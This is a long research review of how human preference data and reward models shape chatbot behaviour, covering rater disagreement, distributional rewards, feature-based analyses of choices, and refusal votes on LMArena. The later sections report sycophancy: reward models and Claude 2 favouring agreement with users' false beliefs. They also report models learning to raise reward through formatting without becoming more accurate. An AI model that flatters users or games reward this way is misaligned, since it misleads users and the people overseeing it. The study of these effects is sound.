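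An average can hide such differences. Suppose that 60% of raters add one point to the score of a longer response and 40% subtract one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters in the larger group choose the longer response 73% of the time, and raters in the smaller group choose it 27% of the time. Overall, raters choose it 55% of the time, as they would if everyone added just 0.19 points. Length would seem to matter little, even though every rater cares about it. A reward model trained on these choices would slightly favor longer responses for everyone, including the 40% who dislike them.

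### What a reward model learns from split judgments

A reward model can represent disagreement among annotators by giving both responses similar scores, so that the predicted chance of choosing either is near 50%. To test whether models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained some on the majority's choices and others on every annotator's choice. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher. In strongly divergent pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it was significantly better than the other.

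| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all choices | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Divergent | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strongly divergent | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were about as confident when annotators split as when they agreed. Training on every choice made them less confident overall but did not help them identify divisive pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula allows a prediction of 50%, so it alone does not explain the failure. One possible reason is that divisive pairs often differ sharply in length or format. A model that has learned to score long, formatted responses higher would then strongly favor one response, even though people's choices depend on taste.

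Language models that judge responses in place of people also often pick a winner when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave a model a common set of instructions for such judges, and it picked a winner in 74% of divergent MultiPref pairs and 73% of those with high agreement. They also examined the 50 prompts that one of their own models rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark made from real users' requests. For 21 of these, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the response that complied. A developer who deliberately made a chatbot more cautious would lose points on these prompts, even though some people prefer caution.

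### Rewards as distributions

Zhang and colleagues instead predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model gives each response an average score and a spread, which together define a bell curve. The difference between two responses' scores also follows a bell curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of annotators who would give that judgment, and training brings these shares closer to the real ones.

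The table shows two cases in which response A leads by an average of 0.5 points. Only the standard deviation of the difference changes between them.

| Predicted judgment | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 2% | 37% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 13% |
| Tie | 48% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 12% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 25% |

With the small spread, nearly everyone either sees a tie or slightly prefers A. With the large spread, most people have a strong preference, but they disagree about which response is better. A single score for each response would show the same half-point lead in both cases.

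The researchers used AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well the models could tell divergent pairs from pairs with high agreement. For models that give each response a single score, they took a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement. For the bell-curve model, they also took the spread into account. A third kind of model predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, and a response counted as divisive if the model predicted both 1s and 5s.

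| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority choices | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Single score, all choices | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Bell curve | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On each dataset, the best new model's AUROC was about 0.16 higher than that of the best single-score model the team trained. The bell-curve model achieved this gain without losing accuracy in predicting choices. An AUROC of 0.615 or 0.648 is still modest, so a developer who used these models to filter out divisive pairs would also discard many that people agree on.

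Part of the gain comes from a weak baseline. Nemotron, an existing reward model, had an AUROC of only 0.400 on MultiPref because its scores for the two responses tended to be further apart when annotators disagreed. Treating a large gap as the sign of disagreement would have raised its AUROC to 0.600, almost as high as the bell-curve model's.

Choices alone are not enough to determine both an average and a spread. Fang, Han and colleagues proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Fixed boundaries between ties, slight preferences and significant preferences help Zhang and colleagues' model avoid this problem, but many datasets record only which response won.

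Fang and colleagues' solution is to label whether each response meets a low standard and whether it meets a higher one. If the standards are scores of 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of meeting the low one and a 16% chance of meeting the high one, its average score and its spread must both be 0.5. Models trained this way did better than the alternatives on four datasets. But the extra labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so the spreads may not accurately reflect how much people disagree.

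A bell curve also has only one peak. If half of raters love a response and half hate it, even a wide curve wrongly predicts that many will be indifferent. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead generates many possible scores for a response, which can form separate clusters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small group of reward models that favor different responses and together reproduce the split among raters.

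These methods don't determine which response a chatbot should give. If people disagree about length, the chatbot still has to find out what the current user wants. Wide disagreement may also mean that individual raters are inconsistent, in which case they may not have stable preferences.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Asking people to judge the same pair again can help separate lasting preferences from passing ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

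The raters preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when they had originally called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but the sample is too small to be confident of that difference. Some of the other 24 judgments may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the opposite response.

Inconsistency on this scale could cause a lot of apparent disagreement. If all raters had the same taste but each picked the response they prefer only 80% of the time, a rater who judged a pair twice would make the same choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, as in the retest. Four raters would all agree on only 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 41% of pairs and would split on the other 59%. That is more than the 39% in MultiPref, but MultiPref allowed ties, and its figure leaves out splits between slight preferences. A split vote alone therefore doesn't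 show that people have different tastes.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether the form of the question affects how often raters agree. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses, both by rating each response separately and by choosing between the two. The same two students judged each pair both ways. Agreement was similar, with a kappa of 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for choices, so neither method was clearly more reliable.

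But the students disagreed strongly about different items under the two methods. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was only 0.25, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and unrelated sets would score roughly 0.1 to 0.15. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. Random inconsistency could also explain this result, because it would make different items look disputed each time. The students did not repeat the task in the same format, so the study can't rule this out.

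The students' agreement with themselves across the two methods (a kappa of 0.50) was somewhat higher than their agreement with each other within one method. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern among 16 people who repeated four language tasks after two weeks. The tasks included judging whether texts were offensive, and the researchers chose items that had divided earlier annotators. Participants gave the same answer as before 74.2% of the time and the same answer as another participant 66.7% of the time, so they disagreed with their own earlier answers about three quarters as often as with another participant's.

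If people differed only by chance, they would agree with themselves no more often than with others. The gaps between self-agreement and agreement with others in both studies suggest that lasting differences between people matter, but that inconsistency causes much of the disagreement. The evidence about AI responses is limited because Dsouza and Kovatchev changed the method between judgments, and Abercrombie and colleagues did not study AI responses.

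Reading an item is a poor way to tell why raters disagree about it. Abercrombie and colleagues had two experts label items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts' agreement with each other (kappa) ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and the final labels did not predict how consistent participants were. Zhang and colleagues' coders agreed more, but they had the easier task of identifying ways the responses differed that might have divided people.

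### Between taste and error

Some raters have no settled opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone in the PRISM dataset who rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers suggest that this person may have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Both reactions could be sincere, so calling either one a mistake would be misleading.

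These examples do not show how common the problem is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected their 44 cases from those in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. Repeated judgments can be fairly stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who judged the similarity of two responses a second time gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point on a five-point scale. But even a small change can reverse a choice if the rater was nearly indifferent.

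Averaging across raters does not always cancel out their inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. Less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower out of 100, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary.

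When raters strongly prefer opposite responses, their disagreement is harder to explain as wavering. This happened in 74 of Zhang and colleagues' 500 MultiPref test pairs, or about 15%. If the same raters kept choosing the shorter response across many prompts, and again when shown the same pairs later, taste would be the best explanation. Most preference datasets lack the information needed to check this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that datasets don't reliably identify who made each choice, and usually don't record the rater's state at the time or what the rater had judged before.

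## Statistical studies of what raters' choices reward

Individual raters disagree, but their combined choices favor some kinds of response over others. Movva and colleagues searched seven datasets for these tendencies without deciding beforehand which differences between responses might matter.

### From a pair of responses to a list of features

Their sparse autoencoder reduces the difference between two responses from 1,536 numbers to 32 features, about four of which are active (not zero) in a typical pair. If a feature stands for bulleted lists, for example, a positive value means that response A has more of them, a negative value means that response B does, and zero means that lists don't distinguish the two. When the researchers tried 128 features, the additional ones were largely redundant and did not improve predictions of raters' choices.

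The autoencoder learns the features, and a language model names them, without data on which response won. The language model therefore cannot make up a plausible reason to fit the result. However, the features are the most regular differences between responses, and some may have nothing to do with preference. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) makes this criticism of reward functions built from such features.

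The names are also approximate. For each feature, GPT-5 proposed five descriptions, and the researchers kept the one whose labels correlated best with the feature's values on 300 pairs. With that many pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 passes their significance test, and between 16 and 31 of the 32 features in each dataset passed. The average correlation was 0.33, so a feature named "uses emojis" may also measure several other things.

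### Reading an effect as a change in win rate

To find out which features predict choices, Movva and colleagues fit a separate regression for each one:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ).

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference between the two word counts, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The constant α accounts for any general tendency to pick A. The coefficient of interest is β. Raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by e^β, so a β of 0.4 would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%.

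The paper also reports each effect as a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that response A wins when it has more of the feature, minus its chance when response B has more, with length held constant. On LMArena, a public website where users chat with two models at once and vote for the better one, the effect of refusing a request is −31 percentage points. If both responses are equally long, a response wins about 34.5% of the time when it refuses and about 65.5% of the time when the other one does. Refusing therefore lowers a response's chance of winning by 15.5 points from an even 50%, which is half the reported figure.

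Refusal has a larger effect on votes than Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, but it matters less overall because it applies less often. The refusal feature is active in 16% of LMArena pairs, while Markdown, which has an effect of +19 points, is active in 45%. Ignoring differences in length, someone who always picked the response that refuses less, and flipped a coin when the feature was inactive, would predict 52.5% of votes correctly. Someone who picked the response with more Markdown in the same way would predict 54.3% correctly.

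Each regression contains only one feature and length, so it cannot separate the effects of features that occur together. Cautious, noncommittal framing has an effect of −21 points on LMArena, and many refusals presumably use such language. Adding the −21 to the −31 for refusals would therefore count some of the same votes twice.

### Results for seven datasets

Of the 160 features that passed the naming test, 98 significantly predicted choices.

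| Dataset | What the choices compare | Predictive features | Strongest effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Two chatbots, by users' votes | 7 of 22 | Refuses the request: −31 |
| Community Alignment | Four responses from one model | 29 of 31 | Prose instead of lists: −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Responses from early Anthropic models | 15 of 24 | Four features tie at 14, including uncertainty or deflection: −14 |
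| PRISM | Responses from 21 models | 13 of 23 | Informative answer of several sentences: +44 |
| Reddit | Comments by Reddit users, by upvotes | 12 of 25 | Concise, direct advice: +31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Responses to many harmful requests | 7 of 16 | Fulfills a harmful request: −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models | 15 of 19 | Coherent, fluent language: +43 |

Raters favored direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting in most datasets. The preference for direct, on-topic answers fits what users say, since ChatGPT users complained most often about misread intent. Formatting is harder to compare with stated reasons, because the ChatGPT study combined it with tone and PARETO removed most of it.

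The preference for lists is also far from universal. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each Community Alignment feature vary between annotators, and the effect of using prose instead of lists varied the most by a wide margin. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, even though it has the most negative effect of any feature in the dataset overall. Fitting only this preference to each annotator, using 16 of their conversations, improved predictions slightly (by 1.1% on the AUC scale).

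The LMArena result for refusals comes largely from requests that a cautious chatbot should refuse. The researchers read the pairs where the feature was strongest and found that one response typically declined to write something sexual or harmful while the other wrote it. Users who type such a request presumably want it fulfilled, which would explain why they vote for the response that complied. Annotators in HH-RLHF had the opposite preference, with an effect of −14 points for going along with violent or illegal requests. A developer who combines the two datasets, as is common, trains the reward model on contradictory preferences.

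The −14 points for uncertainty in HH-RLHF are harder to interpret, because the feature covers both expressing uncertainty and deflecting the question. Annotators may have disliked only the evasive answers. But a reward model could learn from the same choices to penalize any admission of uncertainty, and Movva and colleagues note earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. Raters don't object to every qualification, since in Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the person's circumstances made almost no difference (+1).

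On PRISM, which has many conversations about contested topics, asserting definite opinions had an effect of −8 points and declining to express any opinion had an effect of −14. Both results make sense if raters want a chatbot to discuss the topic without taking a side. Discussing religion neutrally had an effect of +9, and answering a question about abortion with substantive information had an effect of +11. PARETO participants similarly gave fairly high approval to answers that set out both sides, though some praised a chatbot for taking a stance.

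Because each dataset has its own features, Movva and colleagues also had a language model label the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone did well on LMArena but had the most negative effect of the 12 features on PRISM. Criticism that stressed harms did well on Reddit and badly on Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their raters, so these reversals do not show that the raters have different tastes. For example, the same person may enjoy a joke about a film and resent one about a medical problem.

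The effect sizes are not strictly comparable either. For PRISM, the researchers used only the highest- and lowest-ranked responses in each set. For Reddit, they kept only pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Both rules select clear-cut cases, which tends to make effects larger.

Results for features related to length need particular caution. On Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" had an effect of +29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" had an effect of −10, even though the two sound nearly the same. This is possibly because the regression holds word count constant, so it estimates whether the more detailed of two equally long comments is more likely to win. Few real pairs match in length but differ in detail, so the estimate would then depend on whatever else the feature measures.

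The features also account for choices much better in some datasets than in others. They captured 93% of a reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. One likely reason is that the right response in HH-RLHF depends heavily on the prompt. Refusing is good when someone asks how to hurt a neighbor and bad when someone asks for a recipe, but the regression gives refusal the same weight in both cases. In a test that used the full set of numbers instead of the 32 features, adding information about how the response relates to the prompt raised the AUC for HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. The average gain across datasets was less than 0.01.

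### What a dataset cannot measure

Raters' choices cannot reveal a preference for a quality that never differs within a pair, as in the earlier example of secular and traditional values. In the regression, z is then always zero, so every value of β predicts the choices equally well. A preference is almost as hard to detect when the quality rarely differs. If it differs in 100 pairs out of 10,000, the win rate for those pairs has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a real preference of 55% to 45% could not be distinguished from no preference.

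PRISM and Community Alignment show how much a study's findings depend on where the responses come from. Both projects gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, which differed in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four responses with diverse values, so its responses differ mainly in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. None of its 31 named features concerns refusals. Its nearly 200,000 comparisons therefore reveal little about whether participants mind refusals.

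Prompting for diversity can also create misleading preferences. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability had an effect of −34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Another asked for help building a website and got advice about renewable energy for web hosting. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, but a reward model trained on their choices might still penalize sustainability when someone asks about it.

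### How often stated reasons match inferred features

In Community Alignment, a language model matched 60.4% of annotators' explanations to at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. In one match, an annotator chose a bike route because "the list format helps me better read and understand the route", and the most active feature was an itemized list.

If each of the four features had an independent chance to match, the rates of 60.4% and 33.3% would correspond to about 21% for each active feature and 10% for each inactive one. Correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does gives (60.4 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), or about 0.41.

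Even the corrected figure may be too high, because common features are more likely to be active and some are broad enough to match many explanations. For example, "Directly answers with concrete, practical suggestions" distinguishes the responses in 24% of pairs, and annotators often praise practical advice. Active features could therefore match more often just because they describe popular topics. A stricter test would compare each explanation with the active features of another randomly chosen pair. Common features would then appear equally often in both conditions, so any remaining gap would have to come from the particular responses the annotator had read.

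A match also doesn't show whether the annotator saw the feature as a strength or a weakness, because the language model was instructed to count any mention of the topic. Someone who praised a response for its flowing paragraphs would match the feature for prose, although the regression shows that prose usually loses. The 60.4% is therefore the share of explanations that mention a relevant difference, which is a weaker result than agreement about what the annotator rewarded.

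The other 39.6% could have failed to match for several reasons. Some explanations are short or vague, and others concern details too specific to recur across thousands of pairs. One annotator liked that a response made clear that the design program Sketch is made for iOS. No list of 32 features would include that, and the response had said macOS. Annotators may also have noticed factual errors, which the features are unlikely to capture, and some may have been mistaken about why they chose as they did. The match rate does not show how common each of these is. It would help to know how often two annotators who picked the same response give matching explanations, since a statistical method is unlikely to do better.

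A match also doesn't confirm that the stated reason was the real one. Annotators who look for a reason only after choosing will probably mention an obvious difference, and the autoencoder finds obvious differences too.

### Reversing unwanted choices

Inferred features help find the specific choices that teach a model something undesirable. Movva and colleagues tested this with the refusal feature on LMArena. They took the pairs in which the feature was strongest, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, and trained a small reward model on the altered data. They measured how often the model picked the best response in the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%.

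With the original labels, the reward model scored 8.9%, far below what random guessing would have scored, because it had learned to prefer the wrong responses. After the researchers reversed 1,000 labels, it scored 46.2%, and its performance on other skills, including math and following instructions, did not change significantly. The two LMArena releases they used contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small number of votes had a large effect.

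With a score of 46.2%, the model was still wrong more than half the time. A reward model could also improve on a safety test by favoring refusals in general, so a fuller check would include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Reversing a label also replaces the user's judgment with the developer's. That is easy to defend for requests to help with a crime, but harder to defend for adult fiction, which also appears among the pairs with the strongest refusals.

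The same votes affect public rankings of chatbots. Reversing the 1,000 labels changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, which LMArena uses to convert votes into scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size would raise a model's win rate against an equally rated opponent from 50% to about 66%.

### Other ways to choose the features

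Researchers can also choose the features themselves. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) defined 29 properties, including friendliness, admitting limits, supporting the user's stance, and freedom from minor, moderate and severe errors. They took about 5,200 single-turn comparisons from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, and had GPT-4-Turbo rate both responses in each pair on every property that applied. They then used a regression with all 29 properties to estimate how likely a response is to win if it does better on one property and equally well on the rest.

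A response with fewer severe errors had a 62.9% chance of winning, equivalent to about +26 points on Movva and colleagues' scale. Having fewer moderate errors (52.5%) or minor errors (49.0%) made almost no difference. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the response with fewer severe errors had a 76.2% chance of winning, and Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors. This seems to conflict with the ChatGPT study, in which users rated inaccuracy as the most severe problem on average, but those users were rating errors they had noticed. The regression includes errors that users missed, and it doesn't show whether they overlooked a mistake or saw it and didn't mind.

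Users also disliked responses that admitted limits, especially in conversation and after unsafe requests, which fits the later findings on refusals. They favored responses that supported their own stance, a form of sycophancy that experiments can test more directly.

A list drawn up in advance lets researchers test for errors and sycophancy, which Movva and colleagues' features mostly miss. But the measurements depend on GPT-4-Turbo. When four of the researchers checked its output, they agreed with 93.1% of its ratings of basic properties and 85.1% of the errors it reported.

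Other methods ask a language model to propose the features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* has it propose principles for individual pairs, then groups and tests them. Movva and colleagues compared this with their own method on five datasets, taking the ten leading features from each method per dataset. When they put each set of ten into one regression with length, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering "with creativity and clarity", and they missed LMArena users' preferences for Markdown and against refusals. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, *Inverse Constitutional AI* did as well, and when the researchers combined both sets, eight of its principles remained significant, compared with four of their own features. Counting significant features also favors narrow features that each explain a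 little, so it isn't a neutral measure of which method explains choices better.

Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, address the problem that the same quality can matter more in one setting than in another. In their method, PrefExplain, a language model looks at batches of responses from one domain and suggests concepts that might explain why one response won. After merging duplicates, it judges which response in each pair fits each concept better. A regression then splits the weight of a concept into two parts:

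weight in a domain = shared weight + adjustment for that domain.

If clarity had a shared weight of 0.4 and an adjustment of −0.1 for safety questions, its weight on those questions would be 0.3. By the paper's approximation, a weight of 0.3 would raise the clearer response's chance of winning by 15%, from 50% to 57.5%. Penalties push small weights to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

Calderon and colleagues applied the method in eight domains to human choices, two reward models and nine language-model judges. Language-model judges changed their verdict in 10% to 30% of cases when the order of the responses changed. To test whether the concepts were of practical use, the researchers asked the judges to settle these cases by the concepts that mattered most to people, which brought their verdicts up to 10% closer to human choices.

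| Method | Source of the features | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Recurring differences between responses | Finds specific features nobody expected | Misses correctness; names are approximate |
| Li and colleagues | 29 properties defined in advance | Can test for errors and agreement with the user | Limited to what the designers thought of |
| *Inverse Constitutional AI* | Language model's guesses about individual pairs | Readable general principles | Can overlook strong but specific preferences |
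| PrefExplain | Language model's guesses about batches from one domain | Separates general from domain-specific effects | Relies on a language model to find and score concepts |

A language model told which response won can rationalize the choice, as a person can. For example, in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report on comparisons by people in Britain and the United States, researchers had a language model explain choices after seeing which response won. They turned its explanations into features such as "cites named sources", then scored the conversations again without revealing the winners. Adding these features made predictions 1.4 percentage points worse. Their best models predicted about 66% of choices, and nothing they tried raised that figure much. Part of the remainder may be a real preference that no feature captured, and part may be raters' inconsistency.

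Researchers can also ask raters to check the inferences drawn from their choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) showed people what a model had inferred from each choice, such as a liking for emotional films, and let them correct it. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, the corrections improved predictions of choices that had not been given to the model. This is good evidence that people can report something about their preferences that their choices alone do not reveal. The result may not carry over to AI responses, where the method's 15 features captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with about 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

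### Why a predictive feature may not be a cause

Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Brown has smaller classes and comes earlier in the alphabet. A person would guess that class size mattered, but a standard preference model initially treats both differences as equally plausible reasons for the choice.

Collecting more choices helps only if the differences between responses vary independently. Suppose that raters ignore formatting and pick the more accurate response 75% of the time, and that the response with Markdown is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs. Raters would then pick the Markdown response 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60% of the time. The analysis would show an effect of +20 points for Markdown, about the same as the real figure for LMArena, although formatting influenced no one. Holding length constant would not correct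 this error. The researchers would have to include accuracy in the regression and measure it well.

The model that wrote the response is a common source of such errors, since a stronger model may differ from a weaker one in many ways at once. Prolific measured this by adding each model's overall strength to its regression. A response one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal had 1.49 times the odds of winning before the adjustment and 1.28 times the odds after it. In an otherwise even contest, that lowers the chance of winning from about 60% to 56%. The estimate for sycophancy shrank even more. Movva and colleagues did not adjust for model strength in their regressions, so their LMArena and PRISM results may partly reflect which models people like. Community Alignment avoids this problem because all its responses came from one model.

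Changing the responses is a better test. Li and colleagues instructed four chatbots to show either the three properties that people most favored for that kind of prompt or the three they least favored. Two of the researchers compared the results with responses from GPT-4-Turbo on 80 prompts. The most favored properties raised the chatbots' win rates by 0 to 3.75 percentage points, or at most three prompts. The least favored ones lowered them by 2.5 to 20 points. The test was small, and the judges were not ordinary users. Each instruction also changed three properties at once, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

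Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that correlates with raters' choices even if it never influenced them. In the example with Markdown and accuracy, a reward model that cannot check facts would score responses higher for headings and bullet points. A chatbot trained on those scores could raise them by adding formatting, without becoming more accurate.

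## Experiments on agreement, length, formatting and confident tone

Researchers can test whether a quality affects raters' choices by changing it and keeping the rest of the response as similar as possible. They have tried this with agreement, length, formatting and confident tone, all of which could make raters prefer a response without making it more useful. Related studies examine whether training makes these qualities more common and whether raters mention them when explaining their choices.

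### Agreement in preference data

Most later work on the subject starts from the analysis of HH-RLHF by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from the part of the dataset about helpfulness and asked GPT-4 which response in each pair had more of 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user. They then estimated a weight α for each feature:

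P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if GPT-4 found no difference. The method kept each weight near zero unless the data supported a larger one. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset (72%).

No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was always among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthful responses also won more often. But the agreement feature is very broad. It includes giving a vegetarian a recipe without meat, which raters have good reason to reward, as well as endorsing a user's false belief about vaccines.

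Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested false beliefs directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic response higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time. The brief correction's lack of detail may therefore explain much of the 95%. The sycophantic responses were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts using a reward model's scores.

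Five crowdworkers judged each pair. They also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up, so their mistakes show that people without access to sources can miss a well-argued falsehood. Because they did not hold the false beliefs themselves, their mistakes are little evidence of whether people enjoy agreement.

Optimizing for reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers generated up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback to the user's stated opinion and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

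Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) offer the most detailed defense of raters in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's in about 92% of test cases. The table compares preferred responses with the others. The last column, calculated from the rest, leaves out pairs in which both responses agreed with the user equally.

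| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap, in points | Win rate of the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The gaps look small partly because ties are common. When responses to the same prompt differed in agreement, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in two of the datasets, which is close to the earlier estimate for the strongest features. Raters who care only about truth could produce this pattern without a bias toward agreement. Suppose they pick the true response 75% of the time, and the user is right in 80% of the prompts. The response that agrees with the user would then win 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of comparisons.

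Raters who cared only about truth would prefer disagreement when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted the prompts by whether the user's claim was valid, and the results differed between datasets.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
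| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment fits the defense, because its raters slightly favored agreement with valid claims and slightly disfavored agreement with invalid ones. LMArena does not, because its raters favored agreement most when the claim was invalid. The researchers conclude that preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is appropriate, which describes the LMArena results poorly. The +23.4 is uncertain, though, because the paper includes any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with so few the margin of error would be about 13 points. More agreeable responses may also have been longer or less preachy, and the analysis does not adjust for that.

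Training can also increase agreement when a language model grades the responses against written criteria, as many developers now have it do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to make such a judge reward sycophancy, including empathy and social harmony, and used some of them to train a small model. Criteria that emphasized a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that suppressed it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows that badly chosen criteria can increase inappropriate agreement, but not that criteria usually do.

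### Ratings from the people who receive the flattery

A crowdworker who judges someone else's conversation has little reason to care whether the chatbot takes the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 2,405 people instead rated responses about conflicts they had been in or imagined being in. Two of the three experiments used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster and read a response that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

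Participants rated the sycophantic responses 0.46 to 0.90 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, an increase of 9% to 15%. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers varied whether the wording was warm and casual or machine-like, independently of the verdict. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote its own supportive responses to reach the opposite verdict in the same style, then produced a friendlier version of each. The friendlier wording had no significant effect on quality ratings, so warmth does not explain why people preferred the supportive verdict.

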